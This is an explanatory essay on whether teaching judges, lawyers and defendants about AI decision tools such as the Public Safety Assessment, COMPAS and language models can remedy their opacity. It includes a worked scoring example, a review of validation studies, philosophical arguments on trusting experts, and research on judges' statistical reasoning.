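# Teaching judges, lawyers and defendants how AI decision tools work, and the limits of literacy as a remedy for opacity

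## What there is to understand in a decision tool

Judges in the United States consult computed risk scores when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial, what sentence to impose and whether to grant parole. Forensic laboratories use specialised software to interpret some evidence, such as mixed DNA samples. Lawyers and some judges now use language models to search, summarise and draft.

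Often nobody in the courtroom can explain how the software reached its result. A model is opaque to the people who use its output, or are affected by it, when they cannot tell how or why the model produced that output. The cause can be trade secrecy, a reader's lack of training, or the model's size and complexity. One proposed remedy is to teach these people AI literacy, the knowledge and skills a non-specialist needs to use and judge AI systems. Definitions of AI literacy differ on how much mathematics it includes. How much there is to learn depends first on the tool.

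### A points table, a proprietary score and a language model

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk assessment instrument that scores how likely a person is to be rearrested, reoffend or miss a court date between arrest and the end of the case. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) calls it the most widely used pretrial instrument, used in hundreds of localities in at least 26 states. Staff fill it in from court records without interviewing the defendant, and anyone can look up its point values online.

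COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) does a similar job, but it belongs to a private company, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), which provides limited documentation of how it works (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, *Man and Machine*, 2026). Attempts to reconstruct the score from outside suggest that it is close to a simple weighted sum. A defendant may therefore be scored by an ordinary kind of formula whose weights he cannot see, a complaint that reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State v. Loomis* (2016).

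A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a program that continues text, and it was not designed to predict missed court dates. A judge can ask it to summarise a filing, list the arguments for release or estimate a defendant's risk, and it will respond in the same fluent prose each time. It has no fixed list of inputs and no scoring scale, so two judges who word a request differently are in effect asking different questions.

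### Scoring one defendant

Owen, an invented defendant, is 21. Police have arrested him for felony theft and booked him into jail. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanor conviction, for which he served ten days. He has missed one hearing, which was last year. He has no felony or violent convictions.

The PSA turns these facts into three results: a score for failure to appear in court (FTA), a score for new criminal arrest (NCA), and a yes-or-no flag for new violent criminal arrest (NVCA). The points below come from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the initiative that helps courts adopt the tool. A dash means the factor does not count towards that result.

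| Factor | Owen | FTA points | NCA points | NVCA points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | Yes | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offense (one point more if 20 or younger) | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge at arrest | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
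| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Failure to appear, past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Failure to appear, older | None | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total** | | **4** | **7** | **2** |

Owen's ten days in jail add no points because the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *PSA Scoring Grids* count a sentence of incarceration only if it is 14 days or longer.

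A second step converts the totals to a scale from 1 to 6. For failure to appear, scores 1 to 6 correspond to 0, 1, 2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7 points. For new arrest, they correspond to 0, 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–13 points. The violence flag applies from 4 points. Owen therefore scores 4 for failure to appear and 5 for new arrest, with no violence flag. However, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) strictly prohibits courts from calculating scores by hand, to avoid human error, and requires an automated system. It also requires each report to show the person's result on all nine factors, which makes it possible to check the scores.

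Such a check can matter a lot. Suppose the prosecutor dropped the pending charge last week but the database still lists it. Without that charge, Owen's new-arrest total falls from 7 to 4 and his score from 5 to 3, while his failure-to-appear score stays at 4. If the charge still stood and he had served 14 days instead of ten, his new-arrest total would be 9 and his score 6.

Each jurisdiction turns the scores into a recommendation using a release conditions matrix, a grid with one score along each side and a level of supervision in each box. Judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers and pretrial staff usually agree on the matrix together, and the judge may depart from it. Owen's scores of FTA 4 and NCA 5 give Level 2 in the Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*. They give Release Level 3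 in the matrix of Tuolumne County (2024), also in California, and Risk Level 4 in the City of New Orleans' *Decision-Making Matrix*. The level numbers are not comparable across jurisdictions, because each jurisdiction attaches its own conditions to them. In Monterey County, whose court report template accompanies its copy of the Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research tables, Level 2 adds a monthly phone call to the basic conditions and Level 3 a monthly visit in person.

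Some matrices include detention, which goes further than their designers advise. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leaves detention out of the grid because statute decides who is eligible for it. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) reproduces New Jersey's 2018 matrix, which has boxes marked "No Release". Owen gets the third level of pretrial monitoring on that matrix, but with four more days in jail on his record he would get "No Release". The rules for the violence flag also vary by place. In New Orleans, a flag raises the risk level by one. Under the Arizona Judicial Branch's procedure, it leads to a recommendation of maximum conditions if the person is released, before anyone consults the grid.

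### What a weight does

The points have their origin in logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It works in two steps:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is a fact about the person, for instance 1 for a pending charge and 0 for none. Each b is a weight, calculated so that the probabilities fit past cases as closely as possible. The first line adds the weighted facts to a starting value, b₀. The second converts the sum, which can be any number, into a probability p between 0 and 1.

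Zottola and colleagues fitted such an equation with a single input to cases from Pennington County, using the PSA's failure-to-appear score as x and a missed court date as the outcome. For white defendants, their coefficients give z = −1.97 + 0.31 × score, so the weight is 0.31. A score of 4 makes z equal to −0.73 and p about 33%. In the county's records, 32.7% of white defendants with that score missed court. Each further point on the score adds 0.31 to z, which multiplies the odds of a missed date (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) by e^0.31, or 1.36, a multiplier called the odds ratio. The resulting change in probability depends on the starting score. The probability rises from 16% to 21% between scores 1 and 2, and from 33% to 40% between scores 4 and 5.

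A weight describes an association in past data, with the other inputs held fixed. A large weight on a pending charge means that people with pending charges were rearrested more often than otherwise similar people without them. The weight does not explain this difference or measure how blameworthy anyone is.

Christopher Lowenkamp, one of the PSA's developers, told Stanford Law School (2019) that the team rounded the odds ratios from logistic regressions to make scoring easier and the tool more general. By his account, the points table is a simplification of the regression. The regression formula adds coefficients, which is equivalent to multiplying odds ratios, whereas the PSA adds the rounded odds ratios themselves. To turn the points into a probability, somebody has to count how often people with each score appeared in court.

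### Weights without reasons

The PSA adds up points from named factors, so Owen's lawyer can see that the pending charge supplied 3 of his 7 points. Most risk instruments in use are of this classical kind. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one deployed tool with a more advanced method, a random forest (a model that combines the results of many decision trees) used by the Pennsylvania parole board.

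A language model, which has no such table, splits the text it receives into fragments and replaces each fragment with a list of numbers. It multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through simple non-linear functions and repeats this through dozens of layers. The last layer produces a probability for every fragment in the model's vocabulary. The program picks a fragment, appends it to the text and starts again. During training, a computer adjusts all the weights in small steps until the model predicts the next fragment of its training text well.

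All of this is exact mathematics, so anyone with the file of weights, the input text and the rule for picking fragments could in principle recompute an answer. But if a model with ten billion weights described Owen as a poor candidate for release, someone reading one weight per second would need more than 300 years to finish the file, and would still not know what counted against him. No single weight stands for a missed hearing. The same weights also process recipes and tax questions, and what any of them adds to a particular answer depends on the values of a great many others. Because of the non-linear steps, nobody can list the contributions and add them up as in the table above.

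The judge could ask the model for its reasons, but the model would generate an explanation piece by piece, just as it generated the answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation accurately describes the earlier computation. Outside tests are somewhat more informative. For example, one can delete the missed hearing from the file and see whether the answer changes. Researchers have also traced parts of the computation inside some models. So far, neither method gives a court an explanation as plain as "pending charge, 3 points".

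### Use, evaluation and mathematical knowledge

"Understanding the tool" can mean at least three things. Use knowledge is knowing what a tool is for, how to operate it and how to check its output. Evaluation knowledge is knowing how to judge a tool's performance from error rates, base rates, calibration and validation studies. Mathematical knowledge is knowing how a model turns inputs into an output, including the model's form and weights. Each kind helps a judge answer different questions about Owen's PSA report, as follows.

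| Knowledge | Questions it lets a judge answer |
|---|---|
| Use | Does the tool cover this kind of defendant? Does the 5 refer to a new arrest or to a missed hearing? Do the nine entries match the court record? Am I free to depart from the recommendation? |
| Evaluation | How many people with this score appeared in court in this county? Who tested the tool here, when, and on which cases? Does it predict equally well for women and men? |
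| Mathematical | Which facts produced the score, and how much did each add? Would a corrected record change it? How close is this person to the next band? |

Which of these kinds of knowledge a person can acquire depends on the tool. With the PSA, anyone who takes the trouble can acquire all three. With COMPAS, a judge can learn to use the score and read studies of its errors, but the company keeps the weights secret. For a language model, a course in the mathematics would explain how fragments and probabilities work in general, but it would not answer any of the questions in the bottom row for a particular output. People using a language model therefore rely more on use knowledge (such as looking up every case it cites) and evaluation knowledge (such as how often its summaries contain errors).

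Evaluation has a vocabulary of its own. The examples below use the cases that Severson and colleagues studied in two New Mexico judicial districts.

- The *base rate* is the share of a whole group in which the predicted event happens. About 35% of defendants in the First District missed court and about 21% in the Thirteenth.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the tool nevertheless flags. If a court treated failure-to-appear scores of 5 and 6 as a flag, the published counts imply that it would wrongly flag about 10% of those who did appear.
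- The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people in whom the predicted event happens. With the same flag it comes to about 51%, so nearly half of the people flagged came to court.
- *Calibration* is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a report gives people a 73% chance of appearing, about 73 in 100 of them should appear.
- A *validation sample* is the set of past cases, with known outcomes, on which researchers test a tool. For pretrial tools it can contain only people whom a court released, because the others had no opportunity to miss a hearing.
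- *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice in place of checking it against other information. It is a property of the user, and a tool with excellent error rates can still produce it.

Validation studies usually lead with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who failed had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS, with values from 0.64 to 0.73. Because the AUC measures only ranking, a tool can score well on it and still attach the wrong percentages to people. Checking those percentages requires a measure of calibration, which very few validation studies report.

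### The same weights in two places

Tuolumne County's matrix shows a percentage beside each score. A person with Owen's scores is "73% Likely to Appear" and "55% Likely Arrest Free". These figures are probably not local rates, although they look like them, because the Calaveras matrix has the same figures for all twelve scores. They probably come from the Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research template, which contains results from the studies in which the PSA was developed and validated. A county new to the tool cannot know its own rates until it has used the scores for a while and analysed the data. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research therefore recommends a local validation before adoption or, failing that, after one year, and another every few years.

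Two recent validations show how widely results can differ. In New Mexico, Severson and colleagues analysed 10,872 felony cases and found an AUC of 0.713. The share of people who appeared in court fell at every step of the failure-to-appear scale, from 90.0% at score 1 to 48.5% at score 6. In Pennington County, Zottola and colleagues examined 4,570 cases from 2018 to 2021 and found an AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance. At Owen's score of 4, about 63% appeared in New Mexico and 64% in Pennington County, well below the 73% on the California matrices.

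The Pennington result obscures two opposite patterns. Among white defendants the score worked as intended, and the appearance rate fell from 84.2% at score 1 to 53.3% at score 6. Among Native American defendants, who made up 63% of the cases, the appearance rate rose from 43.3% to 59.7%. The weight on the score in the regression equation changes from +0.31 for white defendants to −0.06 for Native American defendants, for whom a higher score was associated with a slightly lower chance of a missed date. A judge could memorize all the points in Owen's table and not know this, because the points are identical in both places.

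Pennington County looks like an outlier. The dozen earlier validations that Zottola and colleagues tabulate rated the PSA's overall predictions of court appearance fair or better. In Pennington County, they could study only people released on their own recognizance, and they did not know how long each person had been at liberty. The county also recorded only the first failure in a case, so a person whom police rearrested early could not also count as having missed court. In the New Mexico data, race was missing for 64.6% of the sample, so Severson and colleagues could not have detected a reversal like the one in South Dakota. Local record-keeping, statutes, hearing schedules and pretrial services can all alter how well a score predicts, and neither team could say which of them accounts for its result.

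Reports can use different adjectives for the same predictive performance. An AUC of 0.66 is "good" on the scale in the Pennington report and "fair" on the one in the New Mexico report, although both scales draw on work by the same researcher, Sarah Desmarais. A judge who reads only the summary could mistake the weaker tool for the stronger one. The two reports are clearer about what to do next. Zottola and colleagues advise Pennington County not to use the failure-to-appear score to set release conditions, and Severson and colleagues recommend that New Mexico keep using the PSA.

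## The case for and against literacy as a remedy

### Three causes of opacity

Different AI tools are opaque for different reasons, and a course can help with only some of them. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between the way people reason and computation that handles thousands or millions of quantities at once.

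A company or agency may keep a system secret to protect a product or to stop people from gaming it. Equivant keeps the weights of COMPAS secret, and a judge cannot learn them through training. Training can still help a lawyer decide what to request when the formula stays secret, such as the validation studies, the error rates and the answers that went into her client's score. If COMPAS is as simple as it looks from outside, a court that obtained the weights would need only modest training to understand them.

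Teaching addresses technical illiteracy directly. Burrell used the term to mean that most people cannot read or write code, and she saw wider education as one response. This obstacle is small with the PSA because the points table and a few worked examples explain the whole calculation.

The mismatch between how a model works and how people reason affects experts as well as novices. Burrell examined a small neural network that recognised handwritten digits and a spam filter that weighted words. She could list the words that mattered most to the filter, but the list did not resemble how a person recognises a scam. Today's language models are far larger than either. Training can teach a judge to discount a model's account of its own reasons, but it cannot teach the judge what counted against Owen.

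### The argument for teaching judges

The most demanding argument for literacy predates the current tools. In *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998), Brewer imagines two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem. To settle the matter, twelve people who know no mathematics hear both sides and vote. Nobody who cared about the truth would trust the result, yet courts do something very similar whenever nonexpert judges and jurors choose between scientific witnesses.

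Brewer's argument has four steps:

1. To choose between competing experts on non-arbitrary grounds, a person must understand the aims and methods of science.
2. Most judges and jurors lack this understanding, so they go by credentials, reputation and demeanor.
3. A choice made on those grounds is arbitrary, even when it happens to be correct.
4. A legal decision that depends on an arbitrary choice is not legally justified.

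He calls the norm behind the last step intellectual due process. *Expertise on Trial* (Dillon, 2018) explains it with a traffic accident. If a court flipped a coin to decide whether the light was red, it would be right about half the time, but everyone would still reject the verdict. Intellectual due process therefore requires reasons for a verdict, and good average accuracy is not enough.

The argument applies fairly easily to risk scores. A score is a claim by absent experts about what a defendant will do, and a judge who cannot assess it has no better grounds for following it than for ignoring it. Either choice can be a mistake, as Beecher-Monas argues about scientific evidence in general. In her account, many judges avoid the science and apply rules of convenience, and so both admit baseless evidence and exclude uncontroversial evidence.

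A second argument for literacy is that judges have a duty to oversee the tool and cannot do so without knowing when it is likely to be wrong. A judge without that knowledge may be free to depart from the PSA's recommendation, but she can only do so always, never or on instinct, none of which is oversight. She remains formally responsible for the decision, even though the score may in practice have determined it. Literacy may still not be enough if judges lack time, information or authority.

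American evidence law has already created a duty of this kind. From 1923 to 1993, federal courts admitted scientific testimony if its underlying principle had gained general acceptance in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to examine the method's reliability themselves, considering factors such as general acceptance and peer review. According to Dillon, Brewer found it ironic that *Daubert* requires lay judges to second-guess experts, which he thought they obviously could not do well.

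### How much would a judge have to know?

Brewer proposes that the same person should wear "two hats", legal authority and scientific competence. Dillon takes this to mean expertise in the relevant field, and objects that a general court hears testimony from epidemiologists, economists, engineers and many others. No judge can be an expert in all these fields, and few people have advanced training in both law and even one of them.

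However, Brewer's wording is less demanding. He asks judges to understand the aims and methods of science and to be competent with "the basic formal tools of scientific analysis". Sampling, error rates and study design are the same tools whether the evidence concerns a chemical or a risk score. A course in evaluation knowledge could go some way towards intellectual due process if these tools are enough, but no course will achieve it if a judge needs expertise in each field.

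Dillon doubts that even the modest version works. He considers judicial training programs and the federal reference manual on scientific evidence inadequate, and warns that they may give judges a false sense of competence. He supports this warning with general psychological research on how people with little knowledge of a skill overrate themselves. That research is suggestive, but it did not test trained judges. *Epistemic Exceptionalism* (2019) describes how overconfident judges can fail to notice that they need independent technical advice, and so decline to appoint a neutral expert who could give it.

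Brewer's skeptical comparison with a coin toss applies only when the experts are sincere, disagree, and have roughly equal credentials. It does not imply that a judge cannot choose sensibly between a recognised statistician and somebody with no relevant training.

### Reasonable trust without understanding

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person can reasonably accept a claim without understanding it. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) he discussed a physics article with 99 authors, none of whom could have done or checked all of the work alone. If the authors had to rely on each other, it seems odd to demand that a reader rely on no one. In Hardwig's view, having good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim is itself good reason to believe the claim. A layperson who insists on working everything out alone may well be less rational than one who defers to experts.

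This suggests that teaching judges how a model works may be the wrong goal. They need grounds for trusting the people who built and tested it. Hardwig also describes this trust as blind, but Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that it need not be. A novice usually lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion but may still have other reasons to think that one expert's grounds are better than another's. For example, a judge may be unable to check a regression but know that two independent teams obtained the same result.

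Goldman calls the task of choosing between disagreeing experts the novice/2-expert problem. He distinguishes esoteric statements, which a novice cannot check, from exoteric ones, which a novice may be able to check now or later. He lists five sources of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests and biases, and track records. A dispute about Owen's score shows what each source can contribute.

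### Five sources of evidence about one score

Suppose police booked Owen, who is Native American, in Pennington County. The prosecutor calls a psychologist, Dr. Hall, who says Owen's failure-to-appear score of 4 is a sound measure of risk. The defense calls a statistician, Dr. Reyes, who says the score should carry no weight. The judge has no training in statistics.

Dr. Reyes could cite the negative regression weight on the score for Native American defendants, but this judge lacks the expertise to assess it. She could also say that Native American defendants with the highest score came to court more often than those with the lowest. The judge has to trust the count, but he can see that the result is the opposite of what the score should predict. Goldman calls the judge's justification direct if he follows the argument from evidence to conclusion himself.

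Indirect justification comes from how the experts perform against each other. If Dr. Reyes answers every point Dr. Hall makes, and Dr. Hall never answers the reversal, the judge has some reason to think Dr. Reyes knows more. Dr. Hall could answer it, for example by pointing to the gaps in the county's records, and a lawyer who knew of such answers could make sure the judge heard both sides. Goldman warns that quick and smooth replies are weak evidence, because a well-coached witness can produce them too.

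**Agreement.** Dr. Hall could point to a dozen earlier validations, most of them favorable to the PSA. Whether numbers should count depends on how independent the opinions are. For two experts who endorse the same claim, the rule of probability is:

odds after hearing both = odds before × L₁ × L₂

L₁ is the probability that the first expert endorses the claim if it is true, divided by the probability that she endorses it if it is false. L₂ is the same ratio for the second expert, given what the first has said. Suppose the judge starts with even odds, and each expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. One endorsement then multiplies the odds by 4, giving a probability of 80%. A second, independent endorsement raises it to 94%. If the second expert repeats whatever the first says, L₂ is 1 and the probability stays at 80%. Goldman makes the same point with a guru whose disciples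 all share his opinions.

The earlier validations used data from other places, so they add new evidence. But they tested whether the PSA predicts court appearance in those places, and the dispute is about whether it does so for Native American defendants in Pennington County. The number of validations is therefore a poor reason for a judge to side with Dr. Hall.

In *The Consensus Rule*, Cheng (2022) proposes basing evidence law on expert consensus. He considers judges and jurors incompetent to decide expert questions and wants courts to ask what the relevant expert community believes instead. In a reply, the sociologist Robert Evans prefers a revised admissibility hearing at which judges use reasoning about expert consensus to decide who may testify and how much weight the testimony deserves. Both proposals suit questions that many scientists have studied, but the expert community on how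 a particular score performs in a particular county may be a single research team.

**Credentials and appraisals.** Both witnesses have doctorates. Dillon identifies two problems in Brewer's treatment of credentials. The first is that somebody has to vouch for whoever awarded them, then for that person, and so on. In practice, courts can stop this regress by relying on reputable universities and journals. The second, more serious problem is that credentials cannot break a tie. Here the judge might give some weight to Dr. Reyes's training in statistics, but only if he knows the disagreement is statistical.

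Evidence about an expert's interests and biases is the easiest for a novice to understand. If Dr. Hall worked for a company that sells risk instruments, the judge would see the conflict of interest at once. But in an adversarial hearing each side usually pays its own witness, so suspicion falls on both. Asking who paid for the studies the witnesses cite may be more informative.

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best source of evidence about an expert. In his example, a novice who cannot check an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a solar eclipse happens when predicted. Witnesses who testify about risk instruments seldom have a public list of past predictions, but the instrument itself builds up a record, because a clerk can count how many released defendants come to court.

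The judge needs some skill to use that record. Whether Owen appears at his next hearing would be almost no evidence on whether people like him appear 63% of the time. The judge needs results for many people, with separate figures for each group, or he would miss a reversal like the one in Pennington County. This takes evaluation knowledge, but he does not need to know how the developers calculated the weights.

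Goldman's framework assumes that the novice hears from two experts. Bail hearings often last only a few minutes, without a statistician in the room, so the judge has no debate to observe or rival witness to compare. The judge can rely only on the tool's track record, if somebody has compiled it, and whatever they learned beforehand. This is a reason to teach judges in advance, but it also limits what they can do with the teaching.

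### Knowing a rule without knowing its reasons

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) that even a judge who understands every step of a calculation may be unable to say whether it is a good one. They distinguish inscrutable models, whose rules are too complex to inspect, from nonintuitive models, which rely on relationships that do not make sense to people. Disclosure and teaching can make a model's rules clear without explaining why those are the rules.

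The PSA is about as easy to inspect as a model can be. It adds two points to Owen's new-arrest score for being 22 or younger, because young defendants were rearrested more often in past data. That pattern does not settle whether a court should hold his age against him, especially since judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency at sentencing. The developers also chose to predict new arrests, which depend on where police patrol as well as on what people do. The points table does not show why they made that choice or what alternatives they considered.

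Selbst and Barocas want developers to document how they built a model, including their choices of data and target. A course can teach a judge to ask why a tool predicts arrests, but the developer has to supply the answer. Selbst and Barocas also doubt that intuition is a reliable test of a rule. People readily invent a plausible story for a relationship, and may reject a valid relationship because they can't think of a story for it. Mathematical knowledge does not correct for these tendencies.

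Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale raise a different objection in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), which deals with the supposed right to an explanation in European data protection law. They describe a "transparency fallacy", the belief that people can protect themselves once they have information. Privacy notices already rely on this belief, but almost nobody has time to read them. Rights to explanation likewise rely on each person to obtain the information, understand it, spot the error and pursue a complaint. Edwards and Veale put more hope in duties on organisations, such as impact assessments and certification, and in rights to erase or move data.

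Their objection is strongest when applied to defendants. Owen is in jail and may have only hours before his hearing. Even if he understood his own report perfectly, he could not discover the reversal in Pennington County, because it appears only when somebody compares thousands of cases. The objection is weaker against teaching judges and public defenders, who can apply what they learn in one course to hundreds of cases. Literacy is also still needed when organisations have duties, since somebody has to be able to tell a careful impact assessment from a careless one.

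### Mathematics or practical judgment?

People who favor literacy disagree about what to teach. *What Is AI Literacy?* (2020), by Duri Long and Brian Magerko, gives a widely used definition that covers the ability to evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool. Their framework also includes concepts such as the difference between general and narrow AI. The European Union's AI Act, as worded before its July 2026 amendment, refers to the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks and possible harm. That wording includes affected persons, so it would cover a defendant as well as a judge, and it does not mention mathematics.

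Gültekin-Várkonyi (2025), in *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*, takes a practical view of that definition, in which what counts as literacy depends on the setting. She says a court should therefore start by examining its own system's benefits and its risks, such as bias, poor explanations and overreliance, then assess what its staff can do and design a curriculum to fit. She offers a questionnaire to begin this process, and says that the European Commission's collection of literacy practices contained no example for legal AI systems.

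In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) argue that common tests of AI literacy measure the wrong thing. They taught two groups of 13 trainees, in 2024 and 2025, as part of a US Navy robotics program. The course covered how to use and evaluate AI, including data quality, bias and how to troubleshoot a failing model. Trainees improved on short quizzes about each unit, which used the same questions before and after. They did not improve significantly on an existing test of general AI literacy or on a version the researchers had revised for workplace use.

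The researchers also wrote multiple-choice questions about realistic situations. In one, a model predicts landing gear failures, but the engineers' reports used to check it contain only vague descriptions such as "mechanical issue". The trainee must recognise that inconsistent labels make it hard for the model to learn. A judge needs to understand the same point to see why it matters that Pennington County recorded only the first failure in each case.

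Among the ten people with complete results, scores on the scenario questions correlated more strongly than scores on the revised literacy test with two of three practical tasks: written reflections on a data-collection exercise (0.70 against 0.24) and training an image-recognition model (0.61 against 0.43). The literacy test correlated more strongly with collecting the data itself (0.51 against 0.39). With ten people, differences of this size can easily arise by chance. Trainees took the scenario test only once, after the course, so it cannot show that they learned anything, and the researchers report no later follow-up. The paper gives the number of people in the first group who took the final literacy test as 3 in one place and 12 in another.

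The study is weak evidence that practical teaching works, but better evidence that the choice of test matters. A course for judges could appear to fail or succeed depending on whether the examiners asked them to define terms or to make decisions. Some questions in the existing test were also already out of date, including one based on the assumption that AI could not understand irony.

The case for teaching mathematics is strongest with simple tools such as the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), where it lets a judge check a score, and weakest with language models. "Practical judgment" about either kind of tool involves some mathematics, because base rates and false-positive rates are fractions that people often confuse. The disagreement is about whether users also need to know how a model computes its output.

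### What each side predicts

The disagreement leads to different expectations about what happens after a course, as follows.

| What to measure | If literacy is an effective remedy | If the skeptics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on advice | People follow more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice | People follow the same advice as before, or become equally wary of all of it |
| Choice between experts | Trained judges can tell sound studies from flawed ones | When credentials match, judges do no better than chance, as Brewer argues |
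| Confidence | It rises only as far as accuracy does | It rises more than accuracy, as Dillon warns |
| Transfer and duration | Skills carry over to a new tool and last for months | Gains are limited to the examples taught, or fade |
| Defendants' cases | More people find errors and win corrections | Little changes unless they also have time, lawyers and access to data |

To test the first row, a study has to include both correct and incorrect advice. A course that teaches people to distrust computers will look like a success if every recommendation in the experiment is wrong, and harmful if every one is right.

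The two camps who favor literacy also make different predictions. If mathematics is essential, people who learn how a model computes its output should make better decisions than people who learn only to evaluate it, at least with tools as simple as the PSA. If Bogart and colleagues are right, the additional mathematics should raise scores on concept tests but do little to improve decisions, and realistic scenarios should predict performance at work better than those tests do.

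## What judges and lawyers know about their tools, and how they use them

### Tests of scientific and statistical knowledge

Many state courts have adopted the approach of *Daubert*, which requires judges to assess scientific methods themselves. Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, surveyed a representative sample of 400 state court judges to find out how well they understood the factors the Supreme Court had listed for this. The judges had particular trouble with falsifiability (whether some test could show a claim to be wrong), which only 5% clearly understood, and with a method's error rate, which only 4% clearly understood.

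The percentages depend on how strictly the researchers marked the answers, which are now about 25 years old, and explaining a concept to an interviewer is a different task from using it in a hearing. Still, *The Hidden Daubert Factor* (2014) notes that in earlier research judges struggled with the error-rate factor and relied on it less than on the others.

A judge who understands error rates can learn a lot about a method by asking one question. Skene (2018), in *Up to the courts*, recounts how Judge Jed Rakoff asked a firearms examiner for the error rate of his method. The examiner said it was zero, because every defendant in his cases had been convicted. But a conviction cannot confirm the examiner's opinion if the jury convicted because of it. Rakoff needed no mathematics to see the problem, only enough knowledge of evaluation to know that an error rate requires an independent record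 of the right answers.

Base rates are harder to reason about. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges for *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001). In one problem, a barrel falls from a warehouse hoist and injures a passer-by. Workers secure barrels carelessly 1 time in 1,000. A carelessly secured barrel breaks loose 90% of the time and a properly secured one 1% of the time. The judges chose one of four ranges for the probability that carelessness caused the accident.

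The answer is easiest to find with whole numbers. Out of a million barrels, workers secure 1,000 carelessly, and 900 of those fall. Of the 999,000 they secure properly, 9,990 fall. So 900 of the 10,890 barrels that fall, or 8.3%, were secured carelessly.

About 40% of the judges chose the correct range, 0–25%. A similar share chose 76–100%, probably because they mistook the 90% chance that a careless barrel falls for the chance that a fallen barrel was careless. The same confusion would lead a judge to misread a risk score by assuming that if a tool flagged 90% of the people who were later rearrested, then 90% of the people it flags will be rearrested. Some judges must have picked the right range by luck, since there were only four. Even so, they did better than doctors, fewer than 20% of whom solved a nearly identical medical problem.

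In 2006 the same researchers gave 252 Florida trial judges three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but 69% of the judges said ten. On average the judges solved 1.23 of the three puzzles, a score between those of students at Michigan and students at Harvard. Judges who said ten cents expected 91% of their colleagues to get the answer right, while those who said five expected 65%. This gives some support to Dillon's worry about overconfidence, although these judges' overconfidence did not come from a course.

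Judges cannot always follow a rule they know. In another experiment by this team, some judges learned that an injured plaintiff had demanded $10 million at a failed settlement conference. They awarded him $2.2 million on average, while judges who had heard no figure awarded about $800,000, even though a settlement demand is not evidence of what an injury is worth. The judges did much better on a question about police searches. Of those who knew that a search had uncovered drugs and a murder weapon, 28% found that the officer had grounds for it, only slightly more than the 24% of those who did not know. The researchers suggest that the judges reasoned step by step because the law on searches is detailed and trial judges know it well. Few judges have comparable practice with base rates.

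Faigman (2025), in *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy*, attributes much of the problem to who becomes a lawyer. Science, technology, engineering and mathematics graduates made up 6.6% of law school applicants in 2023. He adds that judges would need to understand hypothesis testing and research design as well as arithmetic, and he considers it "deeply unlikely" that they will become better trained in science. His evidence is mostly about background and past rulings, so it does more to explain why judges start from a low level than to show that they cannot improve.

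### Training and forensic evidence

Many judges have had some training. For *Judges and forensic science education* (2021), Garrett, Gardner and colleagues surveyed 164 judges from 39 states who had attended courses at the National Judicial College. According to a summary of the survey by CSAFE, a forensic statistics research centre (*Judges and Forensic Science Education*, 2021), the great majority had learned about forensic evidence after joining the bench, and the judges thought law schools should teach more of it. They rated DNA evidence the most reliable and bitemarks and shoeprints the least. On average they underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but by much less than lay people and lawyers do.

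Garrett and colleagues found that judges with more training were more likely to see themselves as gatekeepers and reported excluding a larger share of forensic evidence. But they found no association between training and how reliable judges considered each forensic method. Training may have made judges more willing to act on doubts that their colleagues shared, or judges who already liked to scrutinise experts may have signed up for more courses. The researchers compared judges at a single point in time and relied on the judges' own accounts of their rulings, so they could not establish whether the excluded evidence deserved exclusion or whether any effect of training lasted.

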